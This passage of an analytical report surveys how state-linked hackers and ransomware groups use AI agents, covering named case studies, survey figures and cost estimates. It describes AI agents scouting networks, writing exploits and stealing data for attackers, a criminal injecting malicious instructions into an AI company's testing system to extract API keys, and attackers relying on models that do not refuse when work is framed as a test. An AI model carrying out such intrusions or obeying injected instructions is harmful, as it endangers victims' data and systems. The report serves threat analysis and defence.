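- the contents of mailboxes at two or more makers of drone components
- a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, which the group spent several days taking apart to learn about its design and suppliers
- email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office
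- more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority

It also broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels, to send malware to guests. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had described this method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft's account supports the claim that the hotel operation took place, but doesn't establish how much of it AI carried out.

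With AI, the group had less to do between attacks. A team that once stopped to repair its tools could leave the repairs to agents and carry on. None of these thefts required a kind of attack that was unknown before AI.

### GTG-10007: searching for flaws around the clock

Anthropic traced another espionage operation, GTG-10007, to Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, in China's Hunan province. Two were undergraduates at a university in the province. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the search for flaws to the two students, but Anthropic described them as part of a larger group.

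The group's main project was a search for zero-days. AI agents took apart the software of security products and network devices, looked for possible flaws and wrote exploits. They then tested each exploit privately on the group's own copy of the product, as in Heelan's experiment with QuickJS, and revised it until it worked. One of the products was software that companies install to detect intruders, so a flaw in it could give attackers a way into those companies' networks.

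One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic did not report how many were real, although the group used its own lab to confirm several flaws in the detection software. Murphy and Stone cite a human pace of three weeks per exploit, at which 12 working exploits would take eight or nine specialists a month. The workflow saved less labor than this if many of the flaws were false alarms, or more if the time spent finding them is included.

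Other agents scouted foreign governments' networks and collected public documents about foreign armed forces. Some of this work continued while the operators were away. People built and adjusted the workflows, used the results, and took part in break-ins once there was a way in.

The group targeted about 50 organisations, with mixed results. It took students' personal data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. According to Anthropic, the group's hands-on work was only against victims inside China. That is unusual for a foreign-intelligence team and could equally fit contractors, people practising for a job or ordinary thieves. Anthropic inferred a connection with state interests from what the group collected, but did not name a Chinese agency as its employer.

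The case is the best answer to Manheim's point about unsophisticated attackers, but only a partial one, because students who win interviews for hacking jobs are not novices. It does show that a group with some training and no obvious institution behind it can attempt work that used to need a team of specialists.

### China, Russia, North Korea and Iran

State-linked groups were using chatbots well before any of these operations. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts used by five such groups, from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mainly looked up public information, translated text and fixed code. By November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group had found malware that, while running, used an AI model to write scripts or disguise its own code. In February 2026, the Google team described the gains from the last months of 2025 as productivity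 gains in scouting, social engineering and writing malware.

Google reported in May 2026 that North Korea's APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to study published flaws and check exploits for them. Google's analysts thought the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. Google also reported that UNC2814, a China-linked group, had asked Gemini to act as a security expert and look for flaws in router software, the sort of neglected target that Ptacek expects attackers to turn to.

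Another China-linked group, APT27, used Gemini to speed up work on a program that probably manages a network of relay devices for hiding an attack's origin. This is some of the most tedious work in the 10,000-hour estimate, and AI may save a state more time there than in the break-in itself. Russia-linked attackers used AI to pad their malware with harmless code to disguise it. One program, used against Ukrainian organisations, contained 32 checks of whether the computer's clock was on daylight saving time.

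Since then the groups have moved towards AI agents. TrendAI (2026), the business-security arm of Trend Micro, reported that states used AI in more stages of their intrusions in the first half of the year than in any earlier half-year it had tracked. In one operation by a China-aligned group, an AI agent scouted the target's network and moved between its machines on its own. In November, Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google had found a China-linked group building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

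The NCSC's forecast that states will routinely use AI by 2028 may already have come true. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat-intelligence group, as saying in September 2026 that all of them probably do "in some capacity". That phrase is broad enough to include a spy who uses a chatbot to translate an email.

TrendAI has also compared the four countries. Its *2025 APT Report* labels three of them, while its *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) relates Iranian activity to events in the region.

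| Country | TrendAI's description | Examples of AI use by linked groups |
|---|---|---|
| China | "Full-Stack Anchor": has its own efficient models and the energy to run them | Searching for flaws; agents that scout and move through networks |
| Russia | "Sovereign Fortress": applies AI to war and surveillance despite limited hardware | Rebuilding detected malware; decoy code |
| North Korea | "Asymmetric Saboteur": automates cybercrime to pay for state priorities such as missiles | Studying published flaws and checking exploits in bulk |
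| Iran | Operations increase with regional tension | Help from Gemini at several stages of an attack |

The labels describe the countries' aims better than their hackers' choice of tools. China has its own AI industry, but GTG-1002 and GTG-10007 both used an American model, as did the Russian group. This is partly because the known cases come from Anthropic and Google, which can monitor their own services but not a Chinese company's. Still, these groups accepted the risk that an American company would catch them, which suggests they thought its model was worth it.

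The clearest cases of AI agents carrying out most of an operation involve China and Russia. The public examples involving Iran look more like AI assisting human hackers, which could reflect slower adoption, different suppliers or less attention from investigators.

### More operations or new abilities?

The cases mostly show already capable APTs getting more done. GTG-1002 used ordinary tools on many targets, and GTG-20006 used familiar methods with fewer interruptions. Google drew a similar conclusion from its own investigations. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company's view that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same" while speed and scale have changed.

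How much more they can do depends on how much of the whole operation AI takes over. If *s* is the share of the hours in which AI can help, and *a* is the fraction of those hours it saves, the same people can run

**1 / (1 − s × a)**

times as many operations. Take *a* to be 85%, the middle of Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002. If AI can help with every part of a 10,000-hour operation, people need to supply only 1,500 hours, and the team can run nearly seven times as many. But Anthropic's estimate was for tactical work. If such work makes up half of the total, people still have to supply 5,750 hours, and the team can run only 1.7 times as many.

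The later cases suggest that *s* is growing. GTG-20006 and GTG-10007 used AI to build malware, set up infrastructure and search for flaws, all before an attack begins. Some of the saving is lost when people have to check for results the AI made up or when an analyst has to read what the agents stole. A state could therefore carry out several times as many break-ins without a matching increase in useful intelligence.

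Smaller groups have gained new abilities. Leading intelligence agencies have long searched continuously for zero-days, but now a group that includes undergraduates can do so too. The same would apply to a government that has money and enemies but few trained hackers.

Having more zero-days can also change what a leading agency is willing to do. A zero-day may stop working once a defender notices it, so an agency with only a few has reason to save them for important targets. One that finds a dozen a month can risk using them on a supplier or a town council. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days in use in August 2026, compared with 11 a month earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. The count includes criminals' attacks and doesn't separate the flaws that AI found, and August may have been an unusual month. Still, the increase fits the idea that zero-days are becoming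 less scarce, and is some evidence against the sceptics' observation that exploitation had not risen along with discovery.

No case here shows AI getting an established APT into a target that it could not have reached with enough people and time. But these cases are a poor guide to the limit of what states can do. All of Anthropic's hacking cases up to August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable or Mythos. Investigators also catch noisy operations more easily than quiet ones. According to Markovic, Google thinks that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that help defenders. An agency might well keep such frameworks away from its most valuable targets, or use them there so carefully that nobody has noticed.

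### Why skill no longer points to a state

Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a government was involved, because few others could afford the staff. Anthropic now thinks this sign is no longer reliable. Its 2026 cases include criminals and a lone hacktivist who ran campaigns that would have needed several skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users in the 832-account study used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20.

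AI can make sophistication a less reliable sign of a state attack, even if states attack more than ever. In an invented example, suppose that governments were once behind 90 of every 100 sophisticated attacks. With AI, they double their number to 180, while everybody else goes from 10 to 100. An investigator who blamed a government for every sophisticated attack would have been wrong 10% of the time before AI and 36% of the time after. The error rate rises whenever other attackers' sophisticated attacks grow faster than states' do, which is likely because those attackers had less skill to begin with.

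Other traditional clues to an attacker's identity have weakened too. Otto describes an operation in which, Google believes, AI ran an entire attack without human involvement. The AI compared software before and after a security fix, worked out what the fix repaired, then wrote an exploit and used it. The targets appear to have been French media, entertainment and education websites. Google's analysts found comments in Russian in the code but did not name a group or a state. A language model can write comments in any language, so such comments are now easier to fake. Anyone can also download many of the same attack frameworks, so a state that uses one leaves much the same traces as a criminal who does.

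A government that misjudges who is behind an attack might impose sanctions on another country for something a few students did, or treat the first stage of a military operation as routine crime. Waiting for better evidence reduces these risks, but it gives the attackers more time, and AI has shortened the time that defenders have.

Investigators can still learn a lot from what an attacker wants. GTG-20006 spent days studying the vision system of a military drone, which few criminals would do, and that is better evidence of its purpose than the quality of its malware. Such evidence is weaker when a group collects everything it can reach, or when the stolen data would interest a thief as much as a spy.

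AI has also given investigators new evidence, because the maker of a closed model has records of attackers' instructions that never reach the victim's network. But attackers can use stolen access keys, which make their activity appear to come from a legitimate customer, or switch to open-weight models, which leave no such records with the maker. As open models improve, fewer attackers will have a reason to use a service that can monitor them.

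## What ransomware and extortion groups have done with AI

Like state-linked groups, ransomware gangs and other extortionists have gone from asking a model for help to letting it run parts of an attack. In the best-known early case, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one person had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

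One attacker used Claude Code to scout for targets, collect passwords and get into networks, then threatened to publish the stolen data rather than locking victims' files. Claude Code also helped decide what to steal, went through victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

The gang that Murray and colleagues describe spends ten person-days on each completed attack. At that pace, 17 break-ins would take 170 person-days, not counting failures, and one person has about 30 days in a month. The comparison is rough because stealing data takes less work than stealing it and encrypting everything as well. Anthropic published what the attacker demanded, but not what anyone paid.

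The model's help with the demands may have mattered as much as its help with the break-ins, since Herley thought collecting the money was the harder part of cybercrime. An extortionist who has read the victim's accounts is less likely to ask for more than the victim can pay, or for much less. Threatening to publish stolen data also works even on organisations with good backups.

At the same time, Anthropic described a second criminal, who was based in Britain and offered ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently could not have written working malware alone, and depended on Claude for the encryption and for ways to hide the program from security software.

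AI made a bigger difference to the seller than to the buyers. Affiliates could already rent proven malware for about 20% of each ransom, or $20,000 on a payment of $100,000. A $1,200 package costs much less, but its seller can't repair the code without an AI model. If the encryption is faulty, the files may be lost for good, and victims have little reason to pay a gang that can't restore them.

### One supplier, 200 customers

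By 2026, criminals with more experience were working in much the same way as the lone extortionist. ShinyHunters is a collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it. Anthropic found several sets of accounts that it suspects belonged to the collective's affiliates, and tracks them together as GTG-50014. The affiliates used different tools but followed a similar routine.

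Most of their break-ins began with stolen login details, which they collected in bulk. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Once inside a network, the affiliates often gave AI a general goal, such as finding customer data. The AI examined the system, wrote scripts, ran them and kept trying until it succeeded. The operator may often not have understood the victim's systems at all.

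One of these attacks went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, an affiliate used one developer's stolen access token to take full control of the company's cloud systems in about three hours. Speed alone doesn't prove AI was responsible, since intruders take only 29 minutes on average to reach a second machine. But these operators also had to navigate unfamiliar systems and identify what was valuable, which is the slow part of a manual intrusion.

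The most productive break-ins were at suppliers. One affiliate broke into a company that provides software over the internet and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The data included more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which can let their holder into an account without a password. The affiliate collected these tokens from over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. At another software supplier, an attacker used Claude to speed up a theft that affected thousands of customer organisations.

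Breaking into a supplier makes hands-on work scalable in Herley's sense. If a break-in takes $4,000 worth of work and exposes 200 customers, it costs $20 per customer. The criminals also don't have to negotiate with all 200. ShinyHunters affiliates often demanded payment from the supplier, threatening to leak its customers' data along with its own. A shortage of negotiators, which could otherwise limit a gang's income, then matters much less.

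The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment-card records, and put it on a public website to force the company to pay. They also got into an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

### The 3AM attack on schools

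An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into a group of British schools, and the security company Bitdefender inferred from the attacker's behaviour that they had used AI (Baciu, *3AM Hits European Schools*).

Baciu distinguishes three ways attackers use AI. In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malware. In an AI-assisted attack, people build the tools and use a model to work faster. In an AI-operated attack, the model chooses commands, reads the results and adjusts. Bitdefender judged that the 3AM attack was operated partly by people and partly by AI, the first such hybrid it had investigated.

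Much of the evidence came from the timing of commands. On 13 September 2026 the attacker ran a command and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. After another 49 seconds the attacker changed one part of it, and 47 seconds after that rewrote the whole command for a different Windows tool. The full rewrite took about as long as the small correction, whereas a person would probably have needed longer for the rewrite.

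| What Bitdefender saw | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Gaps of 2 to 16 minutes between simpler commands, before the retries began | A person reading the results and choosing the next task |
| Gaps of 40 to 101 seconds across nine retries, however large the change | A model reading each error and writing another attempt |
| A wrong port and login method for the schools' backup software | A model writing from memory instead of checking the manual |
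| Numbered versions of scripts, labelled output and files confirming success | Habits common in code written by models |

Woollacott (2026) writes in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* that a person appears to have picked the objectives, while an AI agent ran the repetitive steps, interpreted the results and retried whatever failed.

The attacker's clearest use of this method was to connect the schools' separate account systems, so that an account from one would work in another. This is tedious because the settings on both sides must match, and one wrong detail breaks the connection. Bitdefender thinks the job suits a model well, since mistakes can be fixed by reading the error message and trying again. Ransomware gangs also lack people to do this kind of hands-on work.

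Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's computer, so it could not identify the model, tell whether it ran locally, or rule out a person copying commands and results back and forth. A gap of 40 seconds is long enough for that. Nine retries is also a small sample, and a person with several commands prepared in advance could produce similar timings. The mistakes and the style of the scripts make AI the more likely explanation, but the case is stronger evidence that a model wrote the commands than that it ran them without human help.

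Apart from the program that encrypted the files, the attacker mainly used tools built into Windows, plus a few public ones. None of the methods was new, which fits the NCSC's view that AI mainly speeds up familiar attacks. The schools had a chance to notice the most important step, the creation of a new connection between two account systems, because such connections are rare and easy to monitor.

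### Running attacks on someone else's AI account

Criminals who steal access to a commercial model don't have to pay for it or risk losing their own accounts. Companies that build software on a model get an API key, a long password that the provider uses to identify and bill them. Anthropic describes a market in which thieves collect exposed keys from public code, mobile apps and websites, then sell them to brokers. The brokers supply resellers, who offer cheap access to AI models and replace each key when it stops working.

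Some resellers also cheat their customers. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, sold what it called discounted access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

ShinyHunters affiliates stole access keys for AI services from several organisations they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and continued attacking a non-profit. A lone hacktivist used only stolen keys to access AI during a month-long campaign.

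Using a stolen key saves an attacker little money compared with a ransom. Looking like a legitimate customer probably helps more, because the AI's maker can't close that customer's account without disrupting their business. However, the attacker's instructions still pass through the maker's systems, and the key stops working once its owner cancels it.

One Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, moved from ordinary extortion to attacking AI companies. In an earlier break-in, the criminal stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million through extortion or a sale. The criminal later fed malicious instructions to an AI company's automated testing system and got it to reveal the company's keys to several providers' models.

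The criminal's software then switched to the stolen keys and kept attacking. Within about four days it had tried similar methods on roughly 30 AI companies, adapting them slightly each time. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen routes to it, all of which failed. Such a model could have given the criminal abilities that open-weight models might not match for months.

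GTG-50020 also used bots to open exchange and marketplace accounts in bulk, automating steps to get past identity checks, and kept the accounts for later. Anthropic doesn't say whether the criminal laundered money through them. But launderers need accounts that have passed an exchange's checks, so automation may be starting to ease a limit that sceptics thought would be hard to remove.

### What the 84% figure counts

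These cases show what some criminals have done with AI, but not how many attacks involve it. In October 2026 CBS News ran the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, but the figure comes from the *Ransomware Risk Report*, a survey by Semperis, which sells protection for the systems that manage user accounts. The survey covered 1,200 IT and security professionals whose organisations had all suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026).

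According to Semperis, 84% of attacks used AI "in some way", which could mean anything from polishing a phishing email with a chatbot to having an agent run the whole break-in. On a narrower measure in the same survey, 40% of respondents said they had been victims of an "AI-based" ransomware attack. Another 44% said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI systems, which is different from using AI to attack.

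The CBS News article opens more carefully than its headline, reporting that 84% of the surveyed victims had experienced attacks that exploited AI. The share of attacks that involved AI could be lower, because 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks in the past year. For example, if every organisation had suffered two attacks, each with a 60% chance of involving AI, the chance that neither did would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The other 84% of victims would have experienced at least one attack involving AI.

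The larger problem is that victims may not be able to tell whether an attacker used AI. Bitdefender had detailed records of the 3AM attack and still could not say which model the attacker used. A manager whose staff clicked on a well-written email has much less information, and Semperis doesn't explain in its summary how respondents recognised AI. Some probably had good evidence, while others may have assumed that a fast or convincing attack must have involved AI. Victims can also miss AI use that leaves no trace, so the true share could be lower or higher than 84%.

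Other surveys produced different numbers because their questions differed. Proofpoint's *65% of Organizations Affected by Ransomware Say AI Made Attacks More Effective* (2026) draws on a survey of 953 security professionals. In IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), just over a quarter of organisations worldwide reported AI-generated attacks, though the study covered data breaches in general.

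| Source | What it measured | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Semperis | Ransomware that used AI "in some way", as reported by victims | 84% |
| Semperis | Victims who reported an "AI-based" ransomware attack | 40% |
| Proofpoint | Ransomware victims who said AI made the attack more effective | 65% |
| IBM | Organisations that reported an AI-generated attack | Just over 25% |

Proofpoint sells email security, but its chief strategy officer, Ryan Kalember, interprets its result cautiously. Greenberg's *AI Enhanced Two Thirds of Ransomware Attacks* quotes him as saying that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but has improved the attacks that lead to it. That is plausible, because malicious email was the leading technical cause of ransomware attacks in Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), at 26%. None of these surveys, however, can show how often a model operated inside a victim's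 network.

### Why MIT withdrew its 80% figure

A similar, earlier figure had already failed under scrutiny. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024. Two of the four researchers were at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

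The researchers attributed 2,272 attacks, or 80.83%, to groups that used AI by adding up every recorded attack by eight groups, from LockBit's 815 to Funksec's 74. They did not check whether AI had played a part in each attack. This method could count all of a group's attacks as "AI-driven" even if the group's only use of AI was one member once asking a chatbot to correct an email.

The result depended on how the researchers labelled a few large groups. Without LockBit, the share falls from 81% to 52%. For LockBit, they cited a general US government overview of the group, which is weak evidence that AI drove 815 attacks.

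The paper also described WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as AI-powered attacks, although both spread by following fixed rules. It called the Cl0p gang's malware AI-powered because the malware concentrated on valuable files, which ordinary software can also do.

The security researchers Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins ridiculed the MIT Sloan paper on AI-driven ransomware, and Beaumont said it offered no proof. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after the criticism. MIT removed it from its website and said a revised version was on the way, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

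The 2026 survey is better than the MIT paper in one respect, because it is based on victims' accounts of what happened to them. But the two figures, 80% and 84%, measure different things, so comparing them does not show whether criminals now use AI more.

### More attacks, but by how much?

Public attention to AI's role in ransomware and extortion has grown faster than the evidence on its effects. AI has made some attacks faster and has probably made them more common, though nobody can say how much more common. Total ransom income has not clearly risen.

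Every major count of ransomware shows growth, but the rates differ widely. The security company Malwarebytes found that attacks rose 8% in 2025 to a record high (TechCentral.ie, *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025*, 2026). Black Kite's *Ransomware Report 2026* (2026) counted 24.9% more victims than a year earlier and a monthly record of 861 in March 2026. *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026), from the security company Emsisoft, describes new highs from July to September. Many such counts rely on the websites where gangs name their victims, which leave out many victims who pay quickly and sometimes list attacks that never happened.

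AI is only one possible cause. Malwarebytes found that people at keyboards still carried out most intrusions in 2025, so AI-run attacks can't explain most of that year's total. The number of gangs also grew. IBM (2026) found 49% more active ransomware and extortion groups than a year earlier, and DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S‑RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar splintering across more than 800 incidents that the consultancy S-RM handled in 2025. AI may have helped small groups start up, but LockBit's affiliates may also have joined or formed other groups after police disrupted it in 2024.

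The strongest sign of a recent jump comes from October 2026, which some in the industry call "Black October". Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance companies, and most reported large increases in breaches, many between 30% and 100% (Claims Journal, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026). Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, summarized this as a doubling of breaches, which is the top of that range.

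| Company | Change in October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents more than doubled | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, but severe incidents level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos | Incidents flat, billable hours up 23% | October 2025 |
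| Huntress | Flat | October 2025 |

These figures cover all kinds of break-ins, not only ransomware. Some firms also reported requests for help, which can grow faster than actual breaches. On 21 October, European governments took websites offline after the discovery of serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. Worried companies may have asked for checks that found nothing. A victim whom one firm turns away will also call others, so several firms can record the same request.

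Even so, anxiety and double counting are unlikely to explain the whole increase, because several companies reported incidents they had actually worked on. Rapid7's result suggests that much of the growth was in less serious intrusions. Sophos handled as many incidents as before but spent 23% more time on them.

There is no comparable industry-wide measure of speed. The best evidence still comes from individual cases, such as the three-hour takeover by a ShinyHunters affiliate and the retries in the schools attack. These cases show that AI can save criminals time on hands-on work, but not how much it saves on average.

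### Why more attacks haven't meant more ransom

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that ransom payments fell roughly 8% in 2025, to about $820 million, while the number of victims that gangs claimed rose by about half. Gangs therefore received nearly 40% less for each victim they claimed. Chainalysis often raises its totals later as it identifies more of the gangs' accounts, but only a very large revision would bring the payment per claimed victim back to its 2024 level.

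There is no full-year payment total for 2026 yet, but surveys suggest that payments are falling. In Semperis' survey, 59% of victims paid, down from 69% a year earlier and 78% in 2024. The Japanese edition of Sophos' survey, *ランサムウェアの現状 2026 年版* (2026), puts the median payment at $769,000, down from $1 million. About half of those who paid gave less than the attackers first demanded. The 2,158 respondents came from organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, according to Sophos' *79 percent ransomware attacks originate from compromised identities* (2026), so the median doesn't describe very small firms.

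A rough calculation shows how these changes combine. If the number of victims rises by 24.9%, the share who pay falls from 69% to 59%, and the typical payment falls from $1 million to $769,000, total income changes by a factor of

**1.249 × (59 ÷ 69) × 0.769 ≈ 0.82**

That is an 18% fall, which shows that a quarter more victims need not bring in more money. It isn't an estimate of what gangs earned in 2026, because the inputs come from different groups of victims and a median payment can fall while the average rises.

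This fits the sceptics' prediction that ransom income would grow more slowly than break-ins. AI may still have helped criminals, because income might have fallen further without it and profit also depends on costs. If a gang takes in 18% less money but needs only half as many people, each member earns 64% more. Nobody outside the gangs knows how many fewer people they now need.

Victims' costs can rise even when criminals make less money. Sophos found that the average cost of recovering from an attack, excluding any ransom, rose by 11% to $1.7 million. Gangs have also put more personal pressure on people who might refuse to pay. According to Pogorelec, attackers threatened employees' relatives or friends at 37% of the organisations in the Semperis survey, and 23% reported false emergency calls that sent police to someone's location.

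Ransom totals also leave out direct theft. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, about seven times the ransoms that Chainalysis counted for all of 2025. Claims Journal mentions the theft in an article about a month of breaches that the industry attributed to AI tools, but doesn't explain what role AI played in it. A thief who takes cryptocurrency directly doesn't need to persuade a victim to pay, though $6 billion is very hard to launder.

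Gangs that do need to persuade someone may already be short of negotiators. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, told Reuters that when an American firm tried to send its attackers the payment it had agreed to, the gang replied that it was "too busy currently" and asked the firm to wait. That gang had more victims than it could handle, though one case isn't enough to tell how common such delays are. The extortionist with 17 victims had already used a model to set demands and write ransom notes, so other gangs may not stay short of negotiators for long.

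## Whether organisations once left alone are now attacked

More break-ins and busier gangs don't prove that attackers have turned to organisations they used to ignore, because they could be hitting their usual kinds of victim more often. If cheaper attacks are reaching new victims, some more specific changes should follow:

- small and obscure organisations make up a growing share of the victims of hands-on break-ins
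- attackers tailor their work to targets that would not have repaid a person's time
- attackers exploit flaws in software that few people use
- break-ins spread to countries and languages that attackers used to neglect

Each of these could have another cause. Small firms were common victims long before AI agents, because phishing and password guessing reach everybody. A breach at a small firm is therefore weak evidence that attackers' choice of victims has changed, unless a person or an agent worked on that firm's network in particular.

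Reports of attacks can also rise when the number of attacks does not. On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about Artex, an AI hacking tool, while serious outages were affecting Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several banks. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking the outages to the tool. But worried organisations check their records after events like these, and some will find break-ins they would otherwise have missed.

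Insurance can create a similar illusion. The number of claims an insurer receives from small firms is roughly

**firms × share insured × break-in rate × share of victims who claim**

Suppose a country has 10,000 small firms, attackers break into 1% of them each year, and every insured victim claims. If 20% of the firms have insurance, there will be 20 claims. If 30% have it a year later, there will be 30, although the danger to each firm hasn't changed.

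The share of victims that are small firms also rises only if break-ins grow faster at small firms than at larger ones. If hands-on break-ins double for firms of every size, 60 small victims out of 100 become 120 out of 200. The share stays at 60%, even though 60 more small firms have been broken into. The rate of break-ins within each size group is therefore more informative than the share.

### The rise since September

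The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes an increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin quotes the agency calling it "a marked rise" and says organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using agentic offensive frameworks. According to Faisal's *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (2026), the agents tried one internet-facing service after another "in quick succession". Some of these attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold in the network.

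The NCSC found that neither the weaknesses the agents exploited nor the tools they used were new. The frameworks made attacks faster and more thorough. They also made them cheaper, because anyone can download a framework and run it on an inexpensive open model or through an illegal reseller. The agency said a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can find it in minutes. This matters most to organisations that were protected mainly because attackers had not looked for their weaknesses.

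The rise fits the agencies' view at least as well as the pessimists'. In 2025 the NCSC forecast that AI tools would almost certainly lead to more attacks on systems without security fixes, and it now thinks good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Its finding is about the attackers' methods and doesn't show that the victims were smaller than before. Better detection may also explain part of the increase. The frameworks generate a lot of suspicious traffic, so investigators can recognise their use more easily than they could recognise an earlier attacker's use of a chatbot.

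### Artex and neglected systems

Artex got the most attention of any framework in November. Its developer, whom news reports identify as a Chinese security engineer, released it free in the summer of 2026 and said it was for authorised testing. A user types a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn the goal into commands and run them. Artex has no model of its own. The FBI found that attackers mostly ran it on DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and show no visible refusals when the user describes the work as a security test.

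The developer withdrew Artex on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version are still available. The NCSC named five other frameworks, so attackers would have alternatives even if Artex disappeared.

In the alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI reported that attackers had used Artex since at least August, and that some had gone from choosing a target to gaining an administrator's powers in under three hours. The FBI considered the tool especially good at finding systems that get less attention than an organisation's main applications, such as supplier portals, old services and programs built by individual departments. This is consistent with Ptacek's prediction that attackers would stop passing over neglected equipment. It also offers some support for the prediction about obscure programs, because few programs are rarer than those built by a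 single department.

However, large organisations have neglected systems too, and the best-known victims of Artex are prominent institutions. Attackers used it against South Korean financial institutions and stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, describes an attack that reportedly disrupted the Commission's payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements for more than ten days. The Commission knew of no ransom demand. Journalists are much more likely to report an attack on the Commission than one on a dental practice, so these cases don't show who the typical victim is.

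Artex also reached organisations that nobody had picked out individually. After attackers compromised a backup service run by ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' IT, they tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 downstream customers. The FBI counted attempts, not successful break-ins. Attacks through suppliers, such as the SolarWinds hack, predate AI agents.

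*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon found China-linked groups using Artex to steal keys to AI models, then using the stolen keys to pay for the search for more. An attacker can use such a key immediately, without negotiating. In the cost rule, the cost of turning access into money is then close to zero, so a start-up with ten employees and an exposed key may be a worthwhile target even if it could never pay a ransom.

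There still aren't enough attackers to reach everyone. Greig cites a count by the security company Censys of more than 1,600 Artex control panels visible on the internet. Some probably belonged to legitimate testers, and other panels will have been hidden from view. One of Murray and colleagues' estimates for a ten-person gang is 150 attempts a year. At that rate, 1,600 panels would make 240,000 attempts a year, or one for every 1,500 of the world's small and medium-sized enterprises. If each panel instead ran three-hour attempts back to back all year, the total would be about 4.7 million, or one for every 77 enterprises. Even then, most small firms would go a year without a serious attempt on their networks.

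### An activist with 42 targets

In the clearest case of tailored attacks on small organisations, a French-speaking hacktivist with no financial motive used Claude in the spring of 2026 to attack European political parties, think tanks and media, along with companies that supplied their software. Anthropic, which calls the attacker GTG-50029, tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker, working alone, got inside at least 14.

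The attacker directed AI agents that scouted targets, read code and checked one another's findings. Claude also helped develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. The attacker practised on a private copy, then used the exploit to create an administrator's account on at least four victims' sites. On a platform for managing political campaigns, the agents queried an exposed search function until they had copied about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions.

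Some of the intrusions took care and patience. The attacker tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would probably have let the attacker back in. At a media outlet, the attacker added code that collected details of thousands of readers' browsers and looked for the editors' logins.

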